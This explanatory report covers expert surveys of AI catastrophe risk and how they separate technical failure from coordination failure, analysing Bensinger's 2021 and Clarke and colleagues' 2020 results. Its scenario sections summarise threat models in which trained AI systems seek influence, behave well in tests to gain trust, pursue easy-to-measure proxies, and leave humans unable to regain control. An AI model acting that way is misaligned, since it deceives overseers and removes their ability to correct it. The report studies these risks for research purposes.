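# Surveys That Separate Technical Failure from Coordination Failure in Estimates of AI Risk

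## What the surveys try to separate, and why it is difficult

An AI catastrophe estimate is the probability a person assigns to AI doing extreme and lasting damage to humanity. Surveys word the outcome differently, but it is usually an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Nobody can calculate this probability from past cases, so researchers collect judgements. The research group AI Impacts reports in *Scenarios and supporting arguments* that the median machine learning researcher in its large survey put the chance of extinction from human-level AI at around 5–10%, depending on the framing. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated an expected loss rather than a probability of catastrophe. He guessed that failure to align AI, roughly failure to make it pursue what people want, makes the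 future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That figure already allows for the chance that nothing goes wrong. If alignment were certain to fail as badly as possible, Christiano would expect to lose close to 100% of the future's value.

Christiano's guess concerns one cause. The AI Impacts figure combines all causes, so a funder or a government can't do much with it. Suppose two experts both say 10%. One thinks that nobody will work out in time how to build a safe system. The other thinks that companies will know how but will cut corners because a rival is three months behind. The first would spend money on technical research, and the second on regulators, liability rules, inspections and treaties. Because people who can do either kind of work are scarce, some surveys also try to find out what respondents think the cause would be.

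In this report, a technical failure is a catastrophe that happens because nobody worked out how to make capable AI systems reliably safe. A coordination failure is a catastrophe that happens because developers, firms or states did not act together, for example by racing, skipping known safeguards or fighting. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what the people who deployed it intended. Treating misalignment as the same thing as technical failure causes much confusion, because a system can be misaligned either because its developers had no remedy or because they had one and didn't use it.

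Coordination failures come up most often in discussions of multipolar scenarios, futures shaped by many competing AI systems or AI-equipped actors with none in control. The AI Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* traces the idea to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes an example called the "production web", in which companies hand their management over to software and any company that holds back falls behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, too fast for regulators to follow. Eventually they use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

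The production web involves both a technical failure and a coordination failure. The companies' software is misaligned, with objectives at odds with human survival, and competitive pressure keeps any company from stopping. Critch sets out both explanations and gives a remedy for each. The first is to ensure that every agent has strong preferences against human extinction, and the second is to reduce the competitive pressure and build more cooperative ways for the companies to interact. Critch regards the two remedies as complementary and arguably both necessary. That is a sensible view of what to do, but it makes the production web hard to assign to a single category.

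Coordination can also fail without any misalignment. The essay *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that even AI systems successfully aligned with their own sides could fail catastrophically at bargaining with one another. In *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale AI risks, Critch and Russell (2023) criticize most research papers on the subject for considering only a single misaligned system. As a small-scale counterexample, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many firms interacted and erased more than a trillion dollars from the US stock market in minutes, with no one party mainly responsible.

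### Accident, misuse and structure

An older division of AI risk, common among analysts by 2019, overlaps with the one above. It separates accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, from misuse, where people use AI unethically, most clearly out of malice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both labels tend to describe only the last step in a long chain of causes. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which covers how a technology shapes the incentives around it and how those incentives shape what people do with the technology. As a historical example, they used a prominent but still debated reading of the First World War, in which Europe's railways helped cause the war without malfunctioning or being misused, because their interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all.

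A more careful engineer might prevent an accident, and removing a malicious person's motive or access might prevent misuse. A structural risk would remain about as large even if any one person behaved better.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's best example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's brittle vision system, which would make the crash a purely technical accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The crash can therefore be explained as a technical or a structural failure. The engineers would have had no reason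 to disable a braking system that didn't trigger needlessly, and a company under less pressure or facing a stricter regulator might have left the brake on despite the jerky ride. Either change could plausibly have saved the victim.

The labels are also ambiguous. In the comments on a forum post called *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one person suggests that catastrophes caused by negligence, which nobody intends but somebody could have avoided, fall between accident and misuse and may account for a large part of the risk. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replies that people do call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. A respondent who calls a future catastrophe an "accident" may therefore mean either that nobody knew better or that somebody knew better and failed to prevent it.

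Misuse is also hard to classify as either a technical failure or a coordination failure. If a terrorist group gets an AI system to design a pathogen, the system has done what its user wanted, and the developers may have been cooperating well with one another. Some surveys give misuse its own entry. The example below leaves misuse out.

### One hundred imagined futures

Suppose that 30 of 100 equally likely futures end in catastrophe. Nobody can replay a future in practice, but suppose an observer could replay each of those 30 with more technical research, or with more coordination, and see whether the catastrophe still happened.

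| Futures | What happened | Does more research prevent it? | Does more coordination prevent it? | Was the AI misaligned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Developers took care, but nobody knew how to make the system safe | Yes | No | Yes |
| 8 | A solution existed, and a racing developer skipped it | No | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Developers rushed out a system with a flaw that more study would have fixed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
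| 5 | The AI did what its owners wanted, and competition or war caused the ruin | No | Yes | No |
| **30** | **All catastrophes** | **17** | **20** | **25** |

More research prevents 10 + 7 = 17 of the 30 catastrophes, and more coordination prevents 8 + 7 + 5 = 20. These add up to 37 rather than 30 because both counts include the seven futures in which either remedy would have been enough.

Epidemiologists have dealt with this problem for decades. In *On causal and preventive interdependence*, Pearce and Greenland (2023) imagine 1,000 people exposed to both asbestos and tobacco smoke, 35 of whom get lung cancer. Removing the smoke would have prevented 30 of those cases, and removing the asbestos would have prevented 25. These figures add to 55 because 21 patients got cancer only through the joint effect of both exposures. Removing either exposure would have prevented their cancer, so they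 are counted twice.

Ignoring the overlap leads to the mistake of assuming that one cause can account only for the cases the others don't. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe a 1970s paper in which US government scientists proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Some critics added up the shares due to smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, and objected that much less than 40% was left over. Rothman and Greenland call this rebuttal fallacious because it assumes that each case has a single cause. Several causes can contribute to the same case, so the sum of the shares has no upper limit. It would be the same mistake to argue that because misaligned systems account for 25 of the 30 catastrophes, better governance could prevent at most the remaining five, when in the table it would prevent 20.

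The example simplifies reality in at least two ways. It leaves out futures in which both research and coordination were needed, for example because the solution was both undiscovered and so expensive that a racing developer would have skipped it anyway. Replaying such a future with only one remedy would not change the outcome, so it would count towards neither total, and the two totals could add up to less than 30.

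The other simplification is the phrase "more research", which doesn't specify how much or what kind. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, makes this point about public health, where researchers often estimate the share of deaths that would disappear along with some risk factor. In Levine's example, persuading people to eat differently would not have the same effect on mortality as mass liposuction, so "deaths prevented by eliminating obesity" has no definite value until someone specifies how obesity would be eliminated. In the same way, doubling the current research budget might rescue a few of the 17 futures, while a century of unhurried work might rescue all of them and a few others. "More coordination" is similarly vague, since it could mean a voluntary pledge between two laboratories or a treaty with inspectors.

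The effects of the two remedies also overlap. Research that made a safeguard cheap would remove much of the reason to skip it, which would move some of the eight skipped-solution futures into the group that either remedy could have saved. An agreement to slow down helps largely by giving researchers time, so it would move some of the ten into that group too. Two experts could picture the same 30 catastrophes and still fill in the table differently, depending on how much of each remedy's effect on the other they count.

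### Three ways of asking

Surveys that touch on causes mostly use one of three kinds of question, and each would get different numbers out of these same futures.

With a removal question, a researcher asks how much of the risk would disappear if one cause, such as too little research, were gone. For example, Bensinger (2021), in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, asked how likely a drastically worse future is "as a result of humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". A respondent who could see all 100 futures would answer 17%, and the matching answers would be 20% for coordination and 25% for misalignment. This format comes closest to what a funder wants to know, because the answers estimate the effect of fixing a problem. Its weakness is that the answers can overlap, so they can't be added up as shares of the total risk. Working out the overlap also requires the total.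 With 30 catastrophes in the 100 futures, the overlap between research and coordination is at least 17 + 20 − 30 = 7, and it would be larger if the 30 included some that neither remedy would prevent. The wording is also ambiguous, since "as a result of" can mean "would not have happened without", which gives 17%, or "happened only because of", which gives 10%.

In an allocation question, such as the one in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021), the respondent assumes that a catastrophe has happened and divides 100% among listed scenarios. The respondent therefore has to place the seven overlapping futures somewhere, and where they go depends on the list. If the list has the four rows of the table, the answers are 33%, 27%, 23% and 17%, and the only information lost is the overall level of risk. Some epidemiologists do something similar with disease.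 *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* assigns weights to whole combinations of causes instead of single causes, and the weights add up to exactly 100%.

A shorter list of answers works less well. Offered only "too little research" and "too little coordination", a respondent could put the research share anywhere from 33% to 57%, depending on which answer gets the seven. If the answers instead describe what the catastrophe looks like, with "a misaligned AI takes over" and "war or ruinous competition" as the options, the same respondent would answer 83% and 17%. Coordination would have prevented two-thirds of these catastrophes, including 15 of the 25 with a misaligned AI, but a reader could easily take the 83% to mean that the problem is about five-sixths technical.

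In a rating question, the respondent judges the likelihood or severity of each risk separately, and the answers don't have to add up. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, had experts rate 24 AI risks this way, with competition among developers and misalignment as separate entries. For the imagined futures, misalignment would score 25%. Competition would score 20% if the respondent counts every future that more coordination would have saved, or 13% if the respondent leaves out the seven that research would have saved just as well. Together, the 25% and 20% ratings count 15 futures twice. But the same two ratings would also fit a world in which misalignment and competition never occur together and 45 futures out of 100 end badly, so the ratings alone can't distinguish the two worlds.

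## Two linked questions about research and misaligned AI

The question about "not doing enough technical AI safety research" was one of two that Rob Bensinger asked researchers in May 2021. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff tend to be more pessimistic about AI than safety researchers elsewhere.

The survey grew out of a disagreement over the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. Bensinger objected in the comments that this seemed far too low. To show what specialists believed, he quoted a prediction he had made in 2017 about the AI safety researchers at five organisations. He had predicted that at least 80% of them would give more than a 10% chance to the claim that researchers "will fail to solve one or more technical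 AI safety problems" and that the future would permanently lose much of its value as a result. Another commenter asked whether he wanted to bet on it, and Bensinger ran the survey instead.

Both questions in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* asked how likely it is that the future's overall value will be "drastically less than it could have been". The cause was humanity not doing enough technical safety research in the first question, and "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended" in the second. The second cause is almost exactly what this report calls misalignment.

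Three notes explained the questions. The first defined technical safety research as good-quality work on how to get highly capable AI systems to bring about reliably good long-term outcomes. The second specified how much research respondents should imagine. They were to compare our future with that of a world as similar as possible, except that it had put a "huge civilizational effort" into the problem. For example, Bensinger suggested that technology for running human minds on computers might let ten thousand top researchers work together for 200 years of their own experienced time, well before anyone built human-level AI, while changing nothing else about the world. He ruled out a comparison with a world to which God had handed the perfect program. The third note gave the reason for asking both questions. Someone might expect misaligned AI to be a serious danger even after the 200-year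 effort, and would then give a lower answer to the first question than to the second.

Bensinger sent the survey directly to MIRI's researchers and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts passed it on to people at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. About 117 people received it, though that figure includes a guess at how many members of an 85-person OpenAI chat channel belonged to the survey's intended audience. Forty-four (38%) replied. Of the 27 who named an employer, ten worked at FHI, six at OpenAI, five at MIRI, four at Open Philanthropy, two at CHAI and none at DeepMind.

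### The answers

The mean answers were about 30% for too little research and 40% for misaligned AI. The medians were 20% and 30%. Individual answers to each question ranged from about 2% to 98%.

Bensinger published the replies in an anonymised spreadsheet, so readers can compare each person's two answers. One respondent gave ranges, 10–50% and 10–90%, and explained that any single number would be too unstable to mean much. Of the other 43 respondents, 29 gave a higher answer to the second question, nine gave the same answer to both, and five gave a lower one.

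Most of these researchers saw little difference between the two probabilities, and a minority saw a large one. The median gap is 5 percentage points and the mean is 10. The 12 people whose second answer was at least 20 points higher than their first account for more than four-fifths of the total gap, and one of them, who answered 20% and 90%, accounts for a sixth. The other 31 average a gap of about 2 points. The median gap is small compared with how unsure people were. One respondent reported that a few more hours of thought, or a change of mood, could easily move the answers by tens of points.

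Respondents could also tick one box if they had done a lot of technical safety research and another if they had done a lot of governance or strategy work.

| Group | People | First question, mean | Second question, mean | Mean gap (points) | Median gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who gave single numbers | 43 | 30% | 40% | 10 | 5 |
| Technical researchers only | 26 | 34% | 42% | 8 | 5 |
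| Strategy researchers only | 10 | 19% | 32% | 13 | 3 |
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% | 10 | 2 |
| Other named employers | 22 | 19% | 28% | 9 | 5 |
| No employer named | 16 | 33% | 45% | 11 | 4.5 |

The strategy researchers have the larger mean gap, but three of the ten, two at Open Philanthropy and one at FHI, account for about four-fifths of it. The technical researchers have the larger median gap. The strategy group's averages also depend heavily on one person who answered 80% and 95%; without that person, they drop to 12% and 25%. With only ten strategy researchers, the survey can't show whether people who study governance see more danger that research can't remove than technical researchers do.

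The size of the estimates depended heavily on who replied. MIRI's five respondents gave averages about three times as high as respondents at the other named organisations. The mean answers to the two questions differed by about 10 points in both groups, so a different mix of employers would probably have changed the headline numbers far more than the gap between them.

Bensinger cautioned that people's views may have affected whether they replied, and that the averages hide the many caveats respondents attached. Some respondents may also have followed the forum argument that led to the survey, or known that he thought the risk was high. He checked whether MIRI staff had replied at an unusual rate and found that they were about 15% of recipients and 19% of respondents who named an employer. Bensinger deliberately left "drastically less" undefined because many of the catastrophes people worry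 about would destroy nearly all of the future's value, so the exact threshold hardly matters. When readers objected, he agreed that he would probably name a percentage if he ran the survey again. He would count a permanent loss of 10% of the future's potential as an existential catastrophe, while other writers reserve the term for losing most of it.

Shah (2021), in *[AN #152]: How we've overestimated few-shot learning capabilities*, called the numbers "ridiculously non-robust" and asked readers not to cite the survey as experts predicting a 30% chance of doom. A large part of the problem is that people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to go into AI safety. A commenter on Bensinger's later essay *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compared citing such figures without caveats to citing philosophers of religion, who are mostly theists, to prove that most philosophers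 are theists. It's less clear which way to correct for this. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* noted that if people enter the field because random error gave them a high estimate, the true risk is lower than they think. If they are instead better or earlier at spotting the danger, their estimates could be closer to the truth than everyone else's.

### The failed prediction

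Bensinger tested his 2017 prediction against answers to the first question from technical and strategy researchers at the organisations he had named. Eleven of the 19 (58%) gave an answer above 10%, including 10 of the 15 technical researchers (67%). He had predicted at least 80% and reported that he had been wrong, partly perhaps because the field had changed since 2017 and partly because the original claim was doubtful.

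The prediction failed more narrowly than those percentages suggest. Five of the eight people who fell short had answered exactly 10%, so a prediction of "at least 10%" instead of "more than 10%" would have held for 16 of the 19 (84%). People who are unsure tend to give round numbers, so placing a threshold on a round number can shift a result by a quarter of the sample. In *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, Bensinger reported that 91% of respondents gave "double-digit" probabilities on the second question. That is correct, but it includes people who answered exactly 10%, and the share who gave more than 10% is 79%.

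Bensinger's 2017 prediction also differs from his 2021 question. In 2017 he predicted how people would rate the claim that researchers will fail and that disaster will follow. In 2021 he asked how much of the disaster a 200-year effort by ten thousand researchers would have averted. Someone who suspects that the problem has no solution would agree that researchers will fail, but would also expect the ten thousand to fail, so they would count the risk under the 2017 claim and not under the 2021 question. Bensinger called the two "reasonably close", which was probably true for most respondents but not for at least one, whose answers were 26% and 66%.

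### What the gap measures

The gap between the answers does not necessarily measure the risk from bad coordination. Even if research is one half of the problem, misaligned AI that research wouldn't have prevented need not come from people failing to use what researchers know, as a short derivation shows.

Let R be the probability of a ruined future that the huge research effort would have prevented, which is what the first question asks for. Let M be the probability of a future ruined by misaligned AI, which is what the second asks for. Many ruined futures belong to both: the AI was misaligned, and the research would have fixed it. Those futures contribute equally to R and M, so they cancel when one is subtracted from the other. What remains is

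M − R = P(misaligned AI that research would not have prevented) − P(ruin that research would have prevented, without misaligned AI).

The first term, the risk from misaligned AI that research can't prevent, is what most people want to know. The second, the risk of other disasters that research could prevent, is subtracted from it. The gap is therefore a minimum for the first term, and equals it only if misalignment is the only kind of disaster research could prevent. For the respondent who answered 26% and 66%, the first term is 40% if all of the 26% involves misaligned AI. If 6 of those 26 points are other disasters, it is 46%. The two answers don't show which case applies.

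The same answer to both questions can also come from different combinations of the two terms. Someone who answers 10% twice might think that research would prevent every misaligned-AI catastrophe and no other kind. Or they might think that research could not prevent 4 of the 10 percentage points of misalignment risk, but would prevent 4 points of risk from other causes. Or they might not have separated the questions. One of the people who answered 10% to both admitted to not thinking too hard about the difference between them.

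Even if the first term could be isolated, it would include catastrophes with very different remedies. Someone who thinks that aligning a highly capable AI is impossible and someone who expects companies to ignore a known solution could both answer 5% and 45% to the two questions, but the first would want a ban on building such a system and the second would want a law requiring companies to use the solution.

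The gap can also greatly understate coordination failure. In the hundred imagined futures described earlier, the gap would be 25 − 17 = 8, but better coordination would have prevented 20 of the catastrophes. The gap leaves out the seven that either remedy would have prevented, because they count towards both R and M, and the five in which the AI did as it was told, because they count towards neither.

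### What respondents said they meant

Respondents could add comments, and about half commented on how they had read the questions. The comments make it possible to test whether the gap contains what the derivation predicts.

The MIRI technical researcher who answered 26% and 66% gave three reasons for the difference. Somebody might solve alignment, but whoever builds the first transformative AI might apply the solution badly or not at all. Alignment might always make AI somewhat less capable, so that competition leads to disaster. Or alignment might be impossible to solve.

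The first reason is close to a pure coordination failure, or at least a failure of care, since a known safeguard goes unused. The second is partly technical and partly competitive, and involves what safety researchers call the *Alignment Tax*, the performance a developer gives up to make a system safe. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. If it is total, the aligned system is useless, and alignment is "functionally impossible". Between these extremes, the danger depends on how hard developers are competing and whether anyone makes them all accept the tax. Further research might lower it, but this respondent wrote that it might "always" be there, presumably even after the 200-year effort.

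The third reason has nothing to do with whether developers apply what researchers know. An agreement never to build such a system would still prevent the catastrophe, so a broad definition of coordination could cover this reason. But an agreement that strict would also prevent all the disasters that research could have prevented, and the gap leaves those out, so under the broad definition 40 points is too small. Under a narrower definition that covers only the use of known safeguards, 40 points is too large. Nobody knows by how much, because the respondent did not divide the 40 points among the three reasons.

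Other comments give different reasons for the gap. A strategy researcher at FHI gave 10% and 12%, and explained the extra 2 points by saying that people who build AI "might not follow what the technical research says to do". A strategy researcher at Open Philanthropy gave 20% and 50%, saying that work on deployment seemed very important and didn't count as technical research. Both explanations fit the coordination reading well. Another Open Philanthropy researcher, who gave 15% and 50%, included a problem that neither a treaty nor a safety rule would obviously fix: human preferences might be so inconsistent that there was never a good outcome to aim for, and AI might shape people into wanting something arbitrary.

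The respondent with the biggest gap, who answered 20% and 90%, thought that avoiding disaster requires major efforts on many things, and that technical research is necessary but not sufficient. Research alone wouldn't prevent such a disaster, so it doesn't count toward the first answer, but better coordination alone might not prevent it either. This respondent, whose comment doesn't blame any single cause, accounts for a sixth of the survey's total gap.

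Four respondents said how a different reading of a question would have changed their numbers.

| Answers given | The other reading | Answers on that reading | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15%, 30% | The 10,000 researchers build the AI themselves, instead of handing over a blueprint | 30%, 30% | 15 | 0 |
| 10%, 50% | The second question leaves out futures that disappoint only because AI never became advanced enough | 10%, 15% | 40 | 5 |
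| 48%, 56% | "What the people deploying them wanted" covers harmful wishes too | 48%, 38% | 8 | −10 |
| 98%, 96% | Developers who didn't care what happened don't count as having intended something else | 98%, 85% | −2 | −13 |

Each alternative reading is reasonable, and each one shrinks the gap or pushes it further below zero. If all four people had used the alternative reading, the survey's mean gap would have been about 8 points instead of 10. The choice of reading probably affects the mean more than this, because only four people gave such figures.

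The blueprint question in the first row is especially awkward because two respondents resolved it differently. The respondent in that row, a technical researcher at OpenAI, assumed that the researchers would finish their 200 years and hand the results to whoever was building AI, "who may or may not actually follow the blueprint", so a developer who ignores it adds to the gap. A CHAI researcher who answered 68% and 63% noticed the same ambiguity but counted cases where some people do the research and others don't know about it, don't care or don't apply it correctly as part of the first question. Two people with the same fear about careless developers would therefore count it in different places, one in the first question and the other in the gap.

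### When research stands in for coordination

Bensinger asked respondents to imagine a massive research effort that changed nothing else about the world, which several found hard to do. One technical researcher, who answered 25% and 30%, pointed out that a civilisation willing to delay everything for such a project must be willing to give up a lot of competitiveness, and that this willingness alone would remove "the vast majority" of the risk. Another, who answered 20% and 20%, noted that a world with so much technical effort would probably put far more work into governance and ethics too, and wasn't sure how to account for that. For these two, the first question partly measures the effect of better coordination, which raises the first answer and makes the gap smaller.

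The effect can be strong enough to reverse the gap. One technical researcher answered 10% to the first question and 5% to the second, explaining that coordination failures could do enormous damage and that a massive research effort could fix some of them. The comment lists nuclear war, climate change and resistance to authoritarianism, along with the "production web" of competing automated companies from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. This respondent was among those who wrote most directly about coordination failure, yet their gap is minus 5 percentage points, which would make no sense if the gap measured the risk they attributed to coordination failure.

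Two more of the five people with negative gaps gave reasons that match the second term of the derivation. One answered 73% and 70% because some AI risks other than alignment have technical solutions. The MIRI researcher, who answered 98% and 96%, imagined that people might deliberately use AI that did what they asked to save a small part of the future's value, when full alignment would have secured vastly more. In that case, research would have prevented the loss even though no AI disobeyed anyone.

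Respondents also pictured different amounts of research. One MIRI researcher answered 50% and 70% while imagining alignment research going "much better", but not an ideal civilisational effort. Another respondent, who answered 60% and 80%, might have raised the first figure if technical research included philosophy and social science. Because the survey asked about a vast effort, the first answer is closer to an upper limit on what research could do than to an estimate of what it will do. With a realistic budget, the gap between the two answers would be wider, because some technical problems would go unsolved for lack of time or money.

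### Catastrophes outside the second question

The second question covers only cases where AI systems act against the wishes of the people deploying them. It excludes a war between states whose AI systems each serve their own side faithfully, and a ruler who uses obedient AI to make a dictatorship permanent. The researcher who answered 48% and 56% observed that where deployers have bad intentions, the future could be better if the AI ignored their wishes.

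Misuse is a little less clear-cut, because the person misusing a system isn't always the person who deployed it. In the earlier example of a system designing a pathogen for a terrorist group, a respondent could say the system failed to do what the company deploying it wanted, unless the group was running its own copy. Bensinger took the second question to exclude misuse. He found it striking that a broader question that included misuse drew lower estimates in the 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues.

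Competition among obedient systems is perhaps the most important omission for anyone interested in coordination. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a path to permanent loss of human control without any sudden jump in AI abilities. On this account, economies, governments and cultures mostly serve people because people steer them directly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought to function. As AI replaces people in one role after another, that dependence disappears and people's direct influence weakens. In the end people might not be able to secure even what they need to stay alive. Every AI system could be doing what its owner asked throughout, as when rival firms each replace their staff and get the savings they wanted.

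A respondent who worried about this and thought enough research would find a way out could include it in the first answer, because Bensinger defines research in terms of getting good long-term outcomes from AI and doesn't mention obedience. They would have no clear reason to include it in the second answer, so it would lower their gap, even though most people would call it a coordination failure. If they thought research wouldn't help, they would leave it out of both answers.

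Bensinger did not set out to measure coordination. He had planned to ask only the question about research, and the researcher Carl Shulman suggested adding something like the second. The pair was a reasonable way to find out how much misalignment risk people thought would remain after a great deal of research. Measuring coordination failure would have required at least a question about it and a question about the total risk from AI. Without those, someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of ruining the future in total could give the same answers, 10% and 10%, as someone who expects another 30% from wars, dictators and competition between systems that all do as they are told.

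## Dividing an assumed catastrophe among scenarios

Bensinger had no estimate of the total risk from AI to compare with the answers to his two questions. Clarke and two colleagues had asked for one nine months earlier, in August 2020, in an online survey sent to 135 people working on AI safety or governance, of whom 75 (56%) replied. Respondents estimated how likely an existential catastrophe due to AI is, then answered the allocation question mentioned earlier, which listed five scenarios and an "other" option.

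Most recipients worked at one of about a dozen organisations. Like Bensinger's list, the 2020 list included FHI, CHAI, MIRI and Open Philanthropy, but it also included policy groups such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey. Clarke and his co-authors published a shortened version of the results in June 2021 and offered the full version on request, so several of the published numbers are ranges.

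### The five scenarios

The options, closely paraphrased, were these:

| Option | What respondents read |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI system with "goals that are hostile to humanity" quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future contains very little of what people value. |
| Part 2 of "What failure looks like" | Training accidentally produces several AIs that seek influence. Once they are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future. |
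| Part 1 of "What failure looks like" | AIs pursue easy-to-measure goals instead of the ones people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence over the future. Cases that fit either option above don't count. |
| War | A war between humans, made worse by AI, causes the catastrophe. Without developments in AI there would have been no catastrophe, but the immediate cause is deliberate human action, such as using nuclear weapons. |
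| Misuse | One or more actors intentionally misuse AI. Misuse in a war that AI brought about doesn't count. |
| Other scenarios | Anything else. |

The "Superintelligence" option is the scenario most people remember from Bostrom's book of that name. The blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* gives two reasons why AI ability might jump quickly. AIs slightly better than humans might speed up AI research, or, if $10,000 of computing buys a system as clever as an average person, $50,000 might buy one far beyond any genius. Clarke and colleagues later thought it was a mistake to name the option after the book, because the book describes many other scenarios.

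Two of the options come from *What failure looks like*, an essay that Paul Christiano published in March 2019. It offers a two-part story of how things could go wrong, and both parts assume that nobody has solved alignment. Christiano thought that failure would probably not take the form of a malicious AI surprising its creators.

Part 1 describes what Christiano calls "going out with a whimper". It starts from the fact that some goals are much easier to measure than others. It is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade people than to help them find out what is true. Trial and error works well on goals that anyone can measure quickly. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it widens the gap between progress on those goals and progress on goals that are harder to measure. Companies, police forces and legislatures increasingly hand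 decisions to systems that improve the measurable numbers. At first people notice when the numbers improve but the real goals are not being met, and they choose better measures. Eventually the systems become too complicated for people to correct without relying on more systems of the same kind. By then, law enforcement keeps complaints down by suppressing them and hiding its failures. People really get richer for a while, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

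Part 2 describes how training might accidentally produce systems that seek influence for themselves. Developers keep the systems that score well, and an influence-seeking system would score well because good scores lead to more responsibility. Testing for good behaviour may not remove such systems, since behaving well in tests also helps them gain influence. They do useful work for as long as that serves them. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack makes some automated systems fail, others fail in response, and society depends on them too much to recover. Afterwards the survivors share the world with capable influence-seeking systems that they probably can't get rid of. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order one day and nothing happens.

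The other two options involve AI that does what some human wants. A country might attack because AI has given it a temporary military lead, or because it fears that a rival is about to get one. Terrorists might use AI to design a pathogen.

### What respondents answered

The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10% and the mean was 23%. Respondents picked their answers from a fixed list of percentages, and the answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. For a catastrophe within the next 50 years, the median was 5% and the mean was 12%.

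Respondents also estimated the risk in a world where AI safety and governance got no further work or money from people aligned with the overlapping movements of effective altruism, "rationality" and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. The median rose to 25% and the mean to 32%. Respondents therefore expected these communities to reduce the risk by about 9 percentage points on average, more than a quarter of what it would be without them. This is close to a removal question, but it removes technical and governance work together, so the answers don't show how much of the reduction respondents attributed to each.

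When respondents assumed a catastrophe, they divided the probability fairly evenly among the options. The median for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the means were between 15% and 18%. "Other scenarios" had a median of 20% and a mean of 25%. An equal split among the six options would give each about 17%, so the similar means may partly reflect partition dependence, the tendency to shift estimates towards equal shares.

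Respondents disagreed widely, even though the averages were similar. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more. Nearly two-thirds (64%) gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, which means they put at least 70% on the remaining three options. For "Superintelligence", the middle half of answers ranged from 5% to 20%.

Clarke and colleagues also calculated the average distance between respondents' answers and the mean answer, which was between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. If the respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option, the average distance would have been about 28 points. So the researchers disagreed considerably but were not close to fully polarised.

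Respondents were also unsure of their answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as people are about the odds of a fair die). The shares are therefore weak evidence of the scenarios' actual relative likelihood, but decent evidence of what researchers believed in 2020.

The median respondent gave 50% in total to the three scenarios with misaligned AI ("Superintelligence" and both parts of "What failure looks like"). The other half went to war, misuse and everything else, although the field's discussions mostly concerned misaligned AI taking control. 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues pointed out that these respondents might have come to think some other catastrophe would happen first, without finding the "Superintelligence" scenario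 less plausible.

If respondents had split into a technical camp and a coordination camp, those who gave a lot to War would probably have given a lot to Misuse too, and less to the three misalignment scenarios. Bensinger asked about this in the comments, and Clarke and colleagues found only weak correlations between some pairs of scenarios. This is only weak evidence against two distinct camps, because when shares have to add up to 100%, a high answer for one scenario forces others down. Six options with no other pattern would show a correlation of −0.2 between each pair. Respondents had also been asked to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, and Clarke thought the correlations might have been stronger without that rule.

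According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which draws on the unpublished full paper, people in policy worried slightly more than technical people about war and misuse, and slightly less about failing to solve alignment. The difference looked like roughly 10% against 15% on the paper's graphs. People may choose a field because of what worries them, or come to worry about whatever they work on, and the survey doesn't show which happened.

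### Sorting the scenarios by cause

None of the options is called "technical failure" or "coordination failure", so anyone who wants the split has to sort the scenarios. A good way is to ask which remedy would have prevented each one, as with the hundred imagined futures. This is better than the more obvious method of counting the three misalignment scenarios as technical and War as coordination.

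| Option | Mean share | Would solving alignment prevent it? | Would better coordination prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | 16% | Yes, if the developer used the solution | Yes, if developers agreed to wait or to take more care |
| Part 2 | 16% | Yes, if developers used the solution | Possibly, if countries limited their dependence on automation |
| Part 1 | 18% | Mostly | Mostly |
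| War | 15–18% | No | Yes |
| Misuse | 15–18% | Mostly not | Partly, through shared limits on access |
| Other | 25% | Depends on the scenario | Depends on the scenario |

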